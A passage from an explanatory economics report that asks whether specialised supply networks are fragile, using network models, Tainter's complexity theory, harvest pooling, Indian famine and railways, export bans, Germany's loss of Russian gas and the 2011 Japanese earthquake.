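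Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If supply links work 90 per cent of the time, 97 per cent of firms can produce. If they work 85 per cent of the time, 86 per cent of firms can. At the critical value of 27/32, or about 84.4 per cent, 79 per cent of firms can still produce, but just below it none can. Below that value, each stage of the chain is less reliable than the stage that supplies it, and the decline continues until no firm can produce.

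A credit squeeze, an epidemic or a backlog in the commercial courts could make every link slightly weaker. Independent accidents, such as a fire at one factory, average out when there are enough firms. The network is therefore robust to separate accidents but fragile when something weakens all the links at once.

The drop is more sudden in longer chains. If the same formula runs through only ten stages of customised inputs, a fall in x from 0.85 to 0.84 lowers the share of working firms at the end from 87 to 83 per cent. A fall to 0.80 lowers it to 42 per cent. Real supply chains eventually reach standard materials that a firm can buy from anyone, so in most of them the share of working firms would probably fall steeply as x declines rather than collapse at a threshold, though a steep fall could still do great harm.

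Firms can strengthen their links by visiting suppliers, checking odd orders and looking for backups. A firm pays for this itself, but its customers, and their customers, get much of the benefit. A firm whose suppliers are already very reliable can also save money by making less effort. And when new competitors enter the market, profits fall, so firms gain less from being reliable. Elliott and colleagues show that, over a range of moderately productive networks, these pressures leave firms at the critical value. A planner who cared about total output would never stop there, because a little more effort near that value brings an enormous benefit. In highly productive networks, firms make enough effort to stay clear of it.

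The drop happens only if firms need several customised inputs and can't always find working suppliers for them on an open market. In Elliott and colleagues' model of an economy with many networks, a small shock brings down only the fragile ones. The survivors may then pay more for scarce supplies, which can make some of them fragile too. Firms can rebuild their links later, though the authors suggest that this takes several quarters.

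### Parts that are hard to replace

*Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains* (Ferrari and Pesaresi, 2026) examines how quickly production restarts after a disruption. It defines resilience as the probability that a firm restores production in a given period, which is narrower than the meaning used elsewhere in this report. It uses "specialisation" to mean how closely a supplier tailors a product to certain customers. A more tailored part is worth more to a buyer who can use it, but fewer buyers can. A firm that loses its supplier will therefore find that fewer of the alternatives fit.

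Suppose a firm needs N inputs and meets λ possible suppliers of each one per period on average. If the average chance that a supplier's product is compatible is φ, then:

chance of finding one input: f = 1 − e^(−λφ)

resilience = f^N

average time to restart = 1 / f^N

If a firm with ten inputs meets ten possible suppliers of each and half of them are compatible, it has a 93 per cent chance of restarting in any period. If suppliers tailor their products more closely and only a quarter are compatible, the chance falls to 42 per cent and the average wait rises from 1.1 to 2.4 periods. The formula probably exaggerates the delay, since it requires the firm to find all ten inputs in the same period. A car maker that had found tyres but no batteries would normally keep the tyre supplier and continue looking for batteries.

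Ferrari and Pesaresi argue that suppliers tailor their products too much because they ignore the cost to others. If an electric car maker can't find a compatible battery, the firms that make its tyres and cameras lose sales too. In a simple version with two suppliers, each can make a standard part worth £100 that fits 90 per cent of the time, or a tailored part worth £120 that fits 80 per cent of the time. The product needs both parts, and each supplier receives the full value of its own part whenever the product is sold.

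If both suppliers make standard parts, both parts fit 81 per cent of the time and each supplier earns £81 on average. If one switches to a tailored part, its earnings rise to £86.40 but the other's fall to £72. The other supplier then does better by switching too, which leaves each earning £76.80. Each has made a sensible choice, but both earn less than they did with standard parts and the customer's production fails more often.

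In the full model, this happens whenever a product needs more than one input. The result still holds if firms can keep inventories, use several suppliers or make some parts themselves. Shared standards reduce the problem, and the paper gives the European Union's rule on USB-C chargers as an example. The model supports the claim that markets provide too little resilience, but not the claim that tailored products are a mistake. Tailored products are more valuable in normal times, and even a perfect planner would accept some delays to get that extra value.

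### Tainter's argument about rising costs

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a cause other than failures that spread. He thought that societies deal with problems by becoming more complex, adding new offices, specialised occupations, rules and layers of command. This often works, but it takes energy, which includes food and labour as well as fuel. Societies tend to start with the solutions that take the least energy and work best, so each further increase in complexity brings a smaller benefit. Eventually the benefits are too small to justify the extra energy, and the society has little left to deal with the next drought or invasion.

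One attraction of the theory is that it offers a reason why a society might collapse under a familiar kind of problem. *Theories and Models* points out that most societies that collapsed had already survived shortages, invasions and class conflicts. Blaming the final crisis doesn't explain why the earlier ones did so much less damage. Tainter's answer is that a society's solutions had come to require more resources by then.

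Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, built a simple simulation of this idea. It begins with 400 labourers, who produce energy and have random social ties. When energy per head falls below what the society needs, a well-connected labourer becomes an administrator. Administrators produce nothing themselves, but they make the labourers they are connected to more productive. Total energy is:

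E = R × (N_L + N_C^φ)

R, the amount available from nature, is usually close to 1 but occasionally much lower. N_L is the number of labourers without an administrator and N_C is the number with one. The exponent φ is slightly above 1, so coordinated labourers produce more as a group. This φ is unrelated to the compatibility of parts.

With φ = 1.05 and R = 1, one administrator who could coordinate all 399 other people would raise output from 400 to about 538, so the first appointments help a great deal. But once nearly everyone has an administrator, another one adds no coordination and takes away a labourer. With 200 administrators, the remaining 200 labourers produce at most about 261. The society responds to the shortage by appointing more administrators, until nobody is left to produce anything.

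Allowing people to change roles at random largely prevents this outcome, even if only about one person in the whole society switches at each step. But a society that survives in the model can still be very short of energy. In one run with more frequent switching, about half the population were administrators and the society had only about half the energy it needed. The model also lets an administrator become a fully productive labourer at once. Switching would help less if office workers had to learn farming first, as they would in a modern collapse.

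The simulation shows that Tainter's reasoning is consistent, but it is weak evidence that real societies collapse this way. Its rules require an administrator for every shortage and include no way to dismiss one deliberately. Schunck and colleagues defend this by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely simplify themselves on purpose. Yet Tainter has discussed an exception: the Byzantine Empire survived in the seventh century partly by simplifying its army and administration. Jehn's claim that a society can't simply reduce its complexity is therefore too strong as a universal rule, even if doing so is usually difficult.

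Critics also object that complexity is hard to measure. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how it changes over time. Without a measure made before a collapse, a historian can describe almost any failed state as one whose returns on complexity had fallen too low, which makes the theory very hard to refute. The geographer Karl Butzer objected to simplified models of collapse in general, though he agreed that economic or fiscal decline usually comes first.

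Other models give different results. In a simulation of competing premodern societies by Guzmán and colleagues (2018), collapses became less common once societies were complex and farmed intensively on a large scale. That model has a warrior class instead of administrators, and the available food limits the size of this class, so it can't outgrow what the society can support. Schunck and colleagues leave out new technology and new sources of energy, which can raise the benefits of complexity again, as coal and oil did.

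Even if Tainter is right, his argument is only partly about specialisation. A baker and a tax inspector are both specialists, but the baker makes bread, while the inspector is part of the cost of government. A society could have too many inspectors without having too many bakers. Tainter's theory is most relevant where specialists need ever more managers, regulators and accountants to coordinate their work.

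### What remains to be measured

The supply models show how small failures could become large ones when products need several inputs, replacements are scarce and buffers are thin. How much this matters in a real economy depends on quantities that are often unknown, such as the reliability of ordinary supply links. A firm may know how often its own deliveries are late but not how often its suppliers' suppliers fail. Brummitt and colleagues found little data on disruptions, especially in developing countries, and had to use stocks of materials as a rough measure of buffers.

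How easily a firm can replace an input also depends on how much time it has. Elliott and Jackson cite evidence that firms struggle to replace inputs within a few months but find it easier over a year. A short stoppage may do little harm to a furniture maker but a great deal to a water company that has run out of chlorine.

Shared failures are probably the hardest to measure because the most serious ones are rare. Two suppliers may have failed only on different days for twenty years, even though both depend on the same satellite signal or chemical plant. Their past record would not show that both could stop at once.

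The models also assume that firms can still look for replacements. In Ferrari and Pesaresi's equation, λ is the number of suppliers a firm can reach, and reaching them takes working phones, roads and banks. If those failed together, λ would be close to zero, and firms would find new suppliers very slowly or not at all, even if they used standard parts.

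## Were self-sufficient communities safer?

A village that buys nothing has no suppliers to lose, so none of the failures in the supply models can affect it. But it has only its own harvest to eat. Whether it is safer than a trading town depends on how often its harvest fails compared with how often trade fails.

### Sharing harvests

Suppose n regions have the same average harvest. Each region's harvest varies from year to year with standard deviation s, which measures how far a typical year is from the average. The correlation between any two regions' harvests is r, which is 0 if their good and bad years are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

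If the regions put their harvests together and share them equally, each receives the average of n harvests. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the total has n terms of s², one for each region, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each region paired with each of the others. Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², so:

variance of each share = [n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²] / n² = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

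The part with n in it shrinks as more regions join, but the other part, s² × r, never does. If each region's harvest has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the standard deviation of a shared harvest is:

| Regions sharing | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 10.6% | 15.5% |
| 25 | 4.0% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 6.6% | 14.2% |

If harvests follow a bell curve, a region on its own loses 30 per cent or more of its food about one year in 15. If 25 regions with independent harvests shared their food, they would almost never lose that much together. If the correlation between their harvests were 0.5, they would lose that much about one year in 50, and adding another 75 regions would hardly reduce the risk.

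Trade therefore protects very well against a local drought but poorly against a shock that hits every region. The correlation between regions' harvests in ordinary years can also be misleading. European and North American harvests might look nearly independent for decades, but both suffered in 1816, the year after Tambora erupted in Indonesia.

Self-sufficient communities spread their risk by storing grain, though they lost some to rats and damp, and by growing several crops. English peasants often farmed strips scattered around the village, so that hail or flooding in one field did not ruin them. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimated that scattering reduced their output by around a tenth, which suggests how much they feared a bad year. But all the strips were in the same parish, so a drought hit every one.

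### Railways and famine in India

Colonial India is a good place to test the pooling argument, because most people farmed, most fields depended on the monsoon, and railways reached different districts at different times. A bullock cart covered 10 to 30 kilometres a day, while a train could cover 600. Eleven official famines between 1861 and 1906 killed between 15 and 35 million people. Famine rarely affected more than about a fifteenth of the colony in any one year, so there was usually food elsewhere.

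Burgess and Donaldson (2012), in *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?*, used records from 239 districts between 1861 and 1930 to find out whether a lack of rain did less harm once a district had a railway. Their basic equation is:

ln Y = district effect + year effect + γ₁ × RAIL + γ₂ × RAIN + γ₃ × (RAIL × RAIN)

Y is an outcome such as the death rate, and RAIL is 1 if the district has a railway and 0 if it does not. The effect of rain is γ₂ before the railway arrives and γ₂ + γ₃ afterwards. The district effect controls for permanent differences between districts, such as soil quality, and the year effect controls for changes that happened everywhere at once.

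For food prices, they also compared crops within the same district and year, since each crop needs rain in different months. The effect of rain on a crop's price was −0.428 before the railway and −0.014 after it. By these estimates, a growing season with 60 centimetres less rain raised the price by about 30 per cent before the railway and about 1 per cent afterwards, when trains could bring grain in.

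The railway made farmers' money incomes more sensitive to rain, because a poor crop that would once have sold at a high price now sold at an ordinary one. This moved some of the risk from people who bought food to people who sold it. After adjusting for food prices, however, farm incomes became less sensitive to rain.

Low rainfall greatly raised a district's death rate before it had a railway, but had virtually no effect afterwards. The change was in deaths from fevers, bowel diseases and other causes that rise in a famine. Rain had no clear effect on deaths from plague, smallpox and accidents, with or without a railway, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk in the records.

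Donaldson, in *Railroads and the Raj*, found that railways raised real farm income by 18 per cent where the government built them, while lines it approved and surveyed but never built had no effect. This is good evidence that the railways mattered and that their districts were not simply improving anyway. The result for deaths is a little less secure, because officials also became better at organising famine relief during these decades. The year effect controls for a general fall in deaths but not for a gradual fall in the damage each drought did, so some of the effect attributed to railways may be due to better relief.

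However, Donaldson (2009), in *Railroads, economic development and famine prevention*, found that a new line harmed neighbouring regions that had no railway. Terrible famines also struck between 1896 and 1900, when India already had nearly 40,000 kilometres of track. Sweeney, in *Indian Railways and Famine 1875-1914*, calls the railways' effectiveness against famine questionable and notes that officials saw famine as a problem of distributing food rather than producing it. This fits the colony's spending. According to Environment & Society Portal's *Infrastructure and railroads*, it had spent 226 million pounds on railways by 1902 and only 24 million on irrigation, which would have protected some crops.

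In *Famine: A Short History* (2009), the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda includes transport among the reasons famine declined, along with higher incomes, better medicine and organised relief. He also observes that war and dictatorship did more than bad harvests to cause the worst famines of the twentieth century. This is a reason for caution about the pooling formula, which assumes that regions with food are willing to share it.

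### Food for those who can pay

Markets supply food to people who can pay for it, and hungry people may not be able to. The economist Amartya Sen made this central to *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He uses "entitlement" to mean all the food a person can legally obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it as a gift or benefit. A person starves when this entitlement falls below what they need, whether or not the country has enough food.

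Suppose a labourer's daily wage buys three kilograms of rice. If the price of rice quadruples and the wage rises by half, a day's wage buys just over one kilogram, even if the harvest was normal.

Sen thought something like this happened in Bengal in 1943, when between two and three million people died. He calculated that the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and was higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up prices, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace. Sharecroppers, who received part of the crop, were much less likely to become destitute than labourers who earned cash.

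Historians still argue about the size of the shortage. Burgess and Donaldson summarise Ó Gráda's view that the war effort took trains away from Bengal's grain trade and that Japan's capture of Burma cut off an important source of rice. Sen doubted that the lost imports mattered so much. A fungal disease also damaged the rice crop. On either account, people who depended on buying food were in great danger once trade was disrupted.

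Trade can even take food out of a famine area. Sen found that some food moved out of the Ethiopian province of Wollo to Addis Ababa and Asmara during the 1973 famine. Drought had ruined Wollo's farmers and herders, so they could not outbid people in the cities. Better roads alone would have made it easier to move food out.

Closing the market does not guarantee that food stays where people are starving. China exported about four million tonnes of grain in 1959, early in a famine that killed tens of millions, because the state took the grain from the villages and left farmers with no entitlement to the food they had grown.

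On Sen's account, who is safer depends on the kind of shock. A family that grows its own food has some protection when prices soar or wages collapse, but loses its food and most of its income together if its own crop fails. A wage-earner in a distant town may hardly notice that crop failure, but can starve if the wages stop, even when there is plenty of grain nearby. Relief can give farming families both kinds of protection by paying them wages when their crops fail. In the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, the government paid millions of people affected by drought to work on roads and wells, and they spent the wages on grain. Ó Gráda still puts the death toll at 130,000, but the drought might have killed far more people without the wages.

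### Would countries be safer with less trade?

For countries, the question is usually about income, not starvation. When a country opens to trade, it concentrates on fewer industries, so a shock to one of them does more damage, but it also buys from and sells to more countries, so a recession, drought or strike at home does less damage. *Diversification through trade* (Caselli, Koren and colleagues, 2020) used a model to measure both effects and concluded that trade had made incomes steadier in most countries in recent decades. Trade would not have this effect in a country whose shocks came mainly from its one big export industry.

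The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because it hit nearly every country in the same few months. In *Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic* (2021), Barthélémy Bonadio and colleagues simulated its economic effects in 64 countries. They used the share of jobs that people could do from home and the strictness of each country's lockdown to estimate how much work each industry lost. In the simulation, about a quarter of the fall in output came through international supply chains. On its own, that result seems to favour self-sufficiency.

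They then repeated the simulation with countries making their own inputs, and most countries did no better. A factory that replaces a foreign supplier with a domestic one still has a supplier in lockdown. Countries with strict lockdowns could lose more by making their own inputs, because their foreign suppliers had been working more normally than their domestic ones.

The OECD's *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions* (2025) compares today's trading system with one in which every country tries to bring production home by raising tariffs, subsidising its own producers and restricting foreign sourcing. It estimates that the change would reduce world trade by more than 18 per cent and world output by more than 5 per cent, with losses of between 1.1 and 12.2 per cent for individual countries. A speech at the launch gave a range of 3.2 to 13.1 per cent for OECD members,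 which are mostly rich countries. Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns* reports that Canada and Britain could lose more than 10 per cent, India and China would lose least, and no country would gain.

Countries would get little safety for this money. When the OECD applied the same supply shocks to both versions of the economy, output was about equally stable in each, though localisation made it less stable in more than half of the economies.

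A related OECD simulation helps explain why. A disruption in a foreign supplier's industry usually had an effect about a hundredth the size of the original shock, while disruptions in other industries at home tended to have larger effects. In a small share of cases, though, the effect was more than three times the original shock.

These figures probably understate the danger of losing a few vital products. The simulation combines many raw materials into one category, so a firm that loses one mineral can too easily replace it with another. It also leaves out currencies and payment systems. National output is also a poor measure of survival. A country might reasonably give up 1 per cent of its income to guarantee insulin or drinking water in a crisis, even if its income became no steadier.

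Countries also spread their purchases less widely than they could. Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a country's imports and adding up the results. Five equal suppliers give an index of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, and the OECD treats anything above that as fairly concentrated. The pooling formula implies that dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would be just as risky, if suppliers fail independently and are equally reliable. A country that buys 80 per cent of a product from one supplier and 5 per cent from each of four others has an index of 0.65, so its five suppliers protect it about as well as one and a half equal ones.

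At the launch of its review, the OECD (2025) reported that the proportion of goods with concentrated imports rose by about 50 per cent between the late 1990s and the early 2020s. Chinese exports accounted for 5 per cent of import concentration at the start of that period and 30 per cent at the end. The OECD recommends adding suppliers in more countries, which is consistent with the formula as long as the new suppliers do not share the old ones' risks.

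### The case for small farms

Smaje, who reviewed Kemp's book in October 2026, wants a much more radical change than moving factories home. He was a university social scientist before he took up farming, and according to Resilience's *Chris Smaje* he has helped run a small farm in Somerset for twenty years. His book *A Small Farm Future* (2020) argues that far more people should grow food for themselves and their neighbours. Observatory's *Chris Smaje* quotes him describing this "agrarian localism" as farming that is local, provides many jobs and needs little energy, in a less urban world. He calls it "the most benign reality now achievable".

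The word "achievable" is important because Smaje doubts that cheap fossil fuels, and the industrial farming and long-distance trade that run on them, can continue. If he is right, comparing small farms with today's supermarkets is beside the point, because the supermarkets will not last. The OECD's simulations do not test this argument, since they assume that fuel, ships and banks remain available at a price. The disagreement is mainly about how likely these are to become unavailable.

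Recent events support one part of Smaje's case. A British farmer quoted in Front Porch Republic's *Regenerative Farming, Jonathan Swift, and Palantir* (2026) paid 70 to 75 pence a litre for farm diesel before the war in the Middle East and £1 to £1.15 after it began. Fertiliser prices were soaring too. A country that grew all its own food would still depend on others if it imported the diesel and fertiliser. Smaje's low-energy farms would be less exposed to such shocks, although they would need many more workers.

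Small farms can also be productive. FAO's figures imply that farms under two hectares produce nearly twice as much dietary energy per hectare as the world average. But many of these farms are in warm parts of Asia where farmers can harvest more than once a year, and many use bought fertiliser, so the figures are weak evidence of what low-energy farms could produce in Somerset.

The greatest danger to a self-sufficient community is a failed local harvest, a danger that railways reduced in India. In his review, Smaje disputes Kemp's view that grain helped rulers to control people, while root crops helped people to escape because they were harder to tax. His counterexample is the potato in Ireland. By the 1840s, millions of poor Irish people lived largely on potatoes from small plots. When blight destroyed the crop in several successive years, about a million people died, and many of them had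 no money to buy the grain that Ireland was still exporting. They had grown their own food, but on other people's land, on poor terms and with almost no variety.

Smaje would hardly recommend those conditions, and his localism leaves room for exchange. A mixture of local and distant supplies is also easy to defend numerically. If a town takes half of its food from its own fields, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and half from a pool of distant regions, with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, its total supply has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, assuming the two vary independently. The supply would vary more than if the town relied on the pool alone, but the town would still have half its food if deliveries stopped. Whether the mixture is better overall depends on how often deliveries stop and for how long.

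### Export bans

Deliveries can stop because a government orders it. In October 2007, as food prices rose around the world, India restricted exports of ordinary rice to keep it cheap at home. Vietnam and other exporters followed, and some importers rushed to buy before prices rose further. The price of Thai export rice roughly tripled by the following spring, even though the world grew more rice that season than in any before it.

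The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated in 2012 that such trade policies, including tariff cuts by importing countries, caused about 45 per cent of the rise in the world price of rice between 2006 and 2008, and nearly 30 per cent of the rise for wheat. They compared the result to a stadium crowd in which people stand up to see better. When everyone stands, nobody gets a better view, but anyone who stays seated sees less.

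In the pooling formula, an export ban removes a region from the pool just when the others need it. Bans also tend to spread, so supplies can fail in many places at once even when harvests do not. A country that grows its own rice is better off then, and Indian consumers escaped most of the 2008 price rise, but poor importers paid more as a result.

A single government ruled all the districts of colonial India and let grain move between them, a protection that countries lack. Under world trade rules, governments may temporarily ban exports to relieve food shortages and need only give notice and consider the effect on importers. In 2022 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed to exempt from such bans any food that the UN's World Food Programme buys for emergency aid. In 2023 India, which supplied about 40 per cent of the world's rice exports, again banned exports of ordinary white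 rice and kept the ban for fourteen months.

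## How well do specialised economies adapt when a vital supply is cut?

The harm from losing a supply depends largely on how easily people can replace it. When exporters banned rice sales in 2007, for example, their customers could look for other sellers or eat more wheat. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes. If gas becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to other inputs and firms respond by using 1 per cent less gas relative to the rest, the elasticity is 0.1. If they use 5 per cent less, it is 0.5. An elasticity of zero means the proportions stay fixed whatever the price, as with the four wheels on each car.

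### A worked example

The usual formula for this is the constant-elasticity production function. If output and every input equal 1 before the cut, it becomes:

Y = [a × g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output afterwards, a is the input's share of the value of output, g is the fraction of the normal supply that remains, and σ is the elasticity. The formula assumes that workers and machines stay fully employed. When σ is 1, it simplifies to Y = g^a, and when σ is 0, output falls in the same proportion as the supply of the input, so Y = g.

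Suppose an economy loses 30 per cent of an input worth 4 per cent of output. With an elasticity of 0.1, the inner exponent is −9, and 0.7⁻⁹ is about 24.8. The bracket is then 0.04 × 24.8 + 0.96, or about 1.95. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.928, so output falls by about 7 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and cuts.

| Elasticity | 10% of the input lost | 30% lost | 80% lost |
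|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 17% | 76% |
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 80% |

In this table, even an elasticity of substitution of 0.1 avoids about three quarters of the loss that fixed proportions would cause when supply is cut by 30 per cent, but hardly any of it when the cut is 80 per cent. People give up the least valuable uses of an input first, so the harm is small at first but becomes ruinous as the cut deepens. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about specialisation could come from picturing cuts of different sizes.

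### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that seems to make elasticities unnecessary. In an efficient economy, if one producer becomes 1 per cent less productive, total output falls by 1 per cent multiplied by that producer's sales as a share of GDP. Firms buy an input until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs, so losing that unit costs them only its price. The calculation doesn't require knowing who supplies whom. This reasoning underlies the long-run method that Larry Summers mocked with his example of an economy without electricity.

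Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed that Hulten's theorem is a poor approximation for large shocks. Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4 per cent of American GDP, so the theorem implies that a given shock to either should do the same damage. But if Walmart closed, its customers would shop elsewhere. If most of the electricity disappeared, buyers would bid up the price of the rest, so electricity's share of spending would rise and each further unit lost would do more harm than the one before.

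A better approximation uses the average of the input's share of spending before and after the shock:

proportional loss ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × ln(1/g)

During the oil crises of the 1970s, spending on crude oil rose from around 2 per cent to around 8 per cent of world output. When Baqaee and Farhi allow for that rise, their estimate of the damage grows from 0.23 per cent to 0.61 per cent of world output.

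They also note that firms in the same industry can usually replace one another, while whole industries cannot. A country that loses one steelworks can buy steel from another, but if it loses all of them, builders have to manage with timber and concrete. Hulten's theorem is therefore most misleading for correlated shocks, which matter most to the argument about collapse.

### Germany without Russian gas

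Before 2022, Germany bought about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied natural gas (LNG). Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that GDP would fall by between 0.5 and 3 per cent if the supply stopped, compared with 4.5 per cent in the first year of the pandemic.

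They used a model with forty countries and thirty industries, and checked it with the approximation above. Gas imports cost Germany about 1.2 per cent of national spending. If imports fell by 30 per cent and this share quadrupled to 4.8 per cent, the average of the two shares would be 3 per cent. Multiplying that by ln(1/0.7), about 0.36, gives a loss of about 1 per cent.

Many people thought this was reckless. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to use mathematical models that did not work. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of up to about 12 per cent of GDP, and the head of an industry-funded institute warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. Critics feared a cascade in which glassworks would stop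 for lack of gas, medicines could not be bottled for lack of glass, and hospitals would run short.

The German government kept buying Russian gas, but Russia cut deliveries through the main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) describe what followed in *The Power of Substitution*, though Moll and Schularick were among the original forecasters and so were assessing their own work. German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated through most of 2023.

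Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its normal use for those months. Extra imports supplied 33 per cent of normal use. Nearly half of these imports came from Norway, and most of the rest was LNG, largely through Dutch, Belgian and French terminals. Consumption fell by 20 per cent, so Germany could also put additional gas into storage. Households and small businesses used 17 per cent less and industry 26 per cent less.

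If industrial output had required gas in fixed proportion, it would also have fallen by about 26 per cent, but it declined only slightly. Production fell by nearly 20 per cent in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals, but these account for only about a sixth of industrial output, and the losses did not cascade through the rest of industry. Ammonia takes a great deal of gas to make, so BASF sharply reduced production at its main German site and brought in ammonia from its plants abroad. The imported ammonia served its customers just as well. Some glassmakers switched their furnaces from gas to oil, which they could not have done overnight but could do with a few months' warning.

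### Was Germany lucky?

The winter averaged 2.9°C, slightly colder than the average of the four before it, although the most common objection is that it was mild. After adjusting for the long-term warming trend, Moll and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours (TWh) of gas saved in 2022 to the weather. Germany also had some bad luck, because French nuclear reactors were out of service, drought reduced hydroelectric power, and a fire closed a large American LNG plant.

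A second doubt is that the forecast assumed an immediate stop in spring, whereas Germany got another five months to fill its stores. Moll and colleagues reply that the stores still held about 160 TWh when the winter ended, while Germany had imported only about 100 TWh from Russia since April. That seems convincing for the winter that happened, but they also estimate that a year as cold as 2021 would have required another 61 TWh. An April cut-off and a cold year together would have emptied the stores unless people had saved even more.

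Germany also shifted some of the hardship abroad, because a rich country that buys substitute supplies can leave poorer ones short. Europe attracted LNG by outbidding other buyers, and Asia's LNG imports fell from 273 to 252 million tonnes. China's slow recovery from the pandemic explains part of that fall, but Bangladesh stopped buying cargoes on the open market because of the price, and rationed electricity.

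GDP also leaves out some of the harm at home, because it does not count the loss when a country has to pay more for its imports. German workers' real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since at least 1950. Some of the damage to industry lasted. In early 2023 BASF announced that it would permanently close several plants at its main site, including one of its two ammonia plants, and the German economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024. Chinese competition and high interest rates also hurt the economy, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to gas. The forecast covered only the first year and cannot be faulted for what came later, but "manageable" seems a less accurate description of the whole period than of that first year.

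The economist James Hamilton, commenting on Moll and colleagues' paper, objected to its production function because it assumes that all workers and machines stay busy, which rules out a recession. After past oil shocks, Americans paid more for petrol and stopped buying large cars, and car workers lost their jobs even though their factories had all the oil they needed. Hamilton agreed that little of this happened in Germany, where people could turn down the heating. The objection would matter much more if a shock frightened people into cutting their other spending.

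### The earthquake of 2011

On 11 March 2011, Japan's worst recorded earthquake and the tsunami that followed killed nearly 20,000 people and damaged factories, ports and power stations, including the nuclear plant at Fukushima. The disaster cut off parts that manufacturers had designed for particular customers, whereas German industry lost a standard product. Japanese manufacturing fell by about 15 percentage points between February and March.

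*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) used American customs and census records to follow firms month by month. The American subsidiaries of Japanese companies were a good test because they relied heavily on parts from Japan but were thousands of miles from the damage. Their output fell immediately and roughly one for one with their imports, as it would if they had to use inputs in fixed proportions. Boehm and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between these firms' different materials and only 0.03 between materials and other inputs, such as labour and machinery. For other American firms that used Japanese inputs, the elasticity between materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62.

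The subsidiaries probably found substitution so hard because they bought mostly from their parent companies, which made parts to fit their products. One disaster in one country might be unrepresentative, but Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, found a similar pattern over 30 years of hurricanes, floods and other disasters in the United States. Having a supplier in a stricken county reduced a company's sales growth by 2 to 3 percentage points compared with companies that had none, even though these suppliers typically provided only a small share of its inputs.

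Barrot and Sauvagnat found that customers' sales fell significantly only when the disrupted supplier made specific products. They classed a supplier's products as specific if they were not traded as standard goods, or if the supplier spent heavily on research or held many patents. For each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40, and customers did not recover these sales later. Customers' other suppliers also lost business, because a factory waiting for one part stops ordering the rest.

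Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of the Japanese disaster using a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, which covered about half of all firms in the country. They compared firms at different distances along the supply chain from the disaster area. Over the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower among direct customers of firms in the disaster area and 2.8 points lower among those customers' own customers. It was 3.1 points lower among direct suppliers and 2.1 points lower among the firms that supplied them.

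The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off national growth in the following year, and would have taken off only 0.21 points if firms in the disaster area had not traded with firms elsewhere. So these trading links more than doubled the damage, as Kemp's argument implies. But one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded reduced the output of a highly specialised economy by less than half a per cent.

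The loss was small partly because the stoppages were short. Japanese manufacturing was back to its previous trend by July. At Naka, north-east of Tokyo, the earthquake wrecked a factory that made a large share of the world's microcontrollers for cars. Nobody found a substitute for the chips while it was shut. Carmakers and equipment firms adapted by sending as many as 2,500 people a day, including engineers, to help repair the factory, and it restarted on 1 June, months earlier than its owner had first expected.

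### Feeding Britain in wartime

The American economist Mancur Olson made an older case for optimism in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), a study of British food supplies in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Britain depended more on imported food in each successive war, and its enemies tried to cut off those imports each time, but the country never starved. Olson argued that people confuse a product with the need it meets. No one can live without food, but almost any single food has a substitute, and so do most ways of producing it.

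Before the Second World War, Britain imported about two thirds of its food, and during the war those imports fell by roughly half. Farmers ploughed up about six million acres of grassland, because a field feeds many more people when it grows wheat or potatoes than when it is pasture for cattle. Millers put 85 per cent of each grain into flour instead of about 73 per cent, which produced a sixth more flour from the same wheat but made a greyish loaf that few people liked. The government rationed meat, butter and sugar but did not ration bread until after the war.

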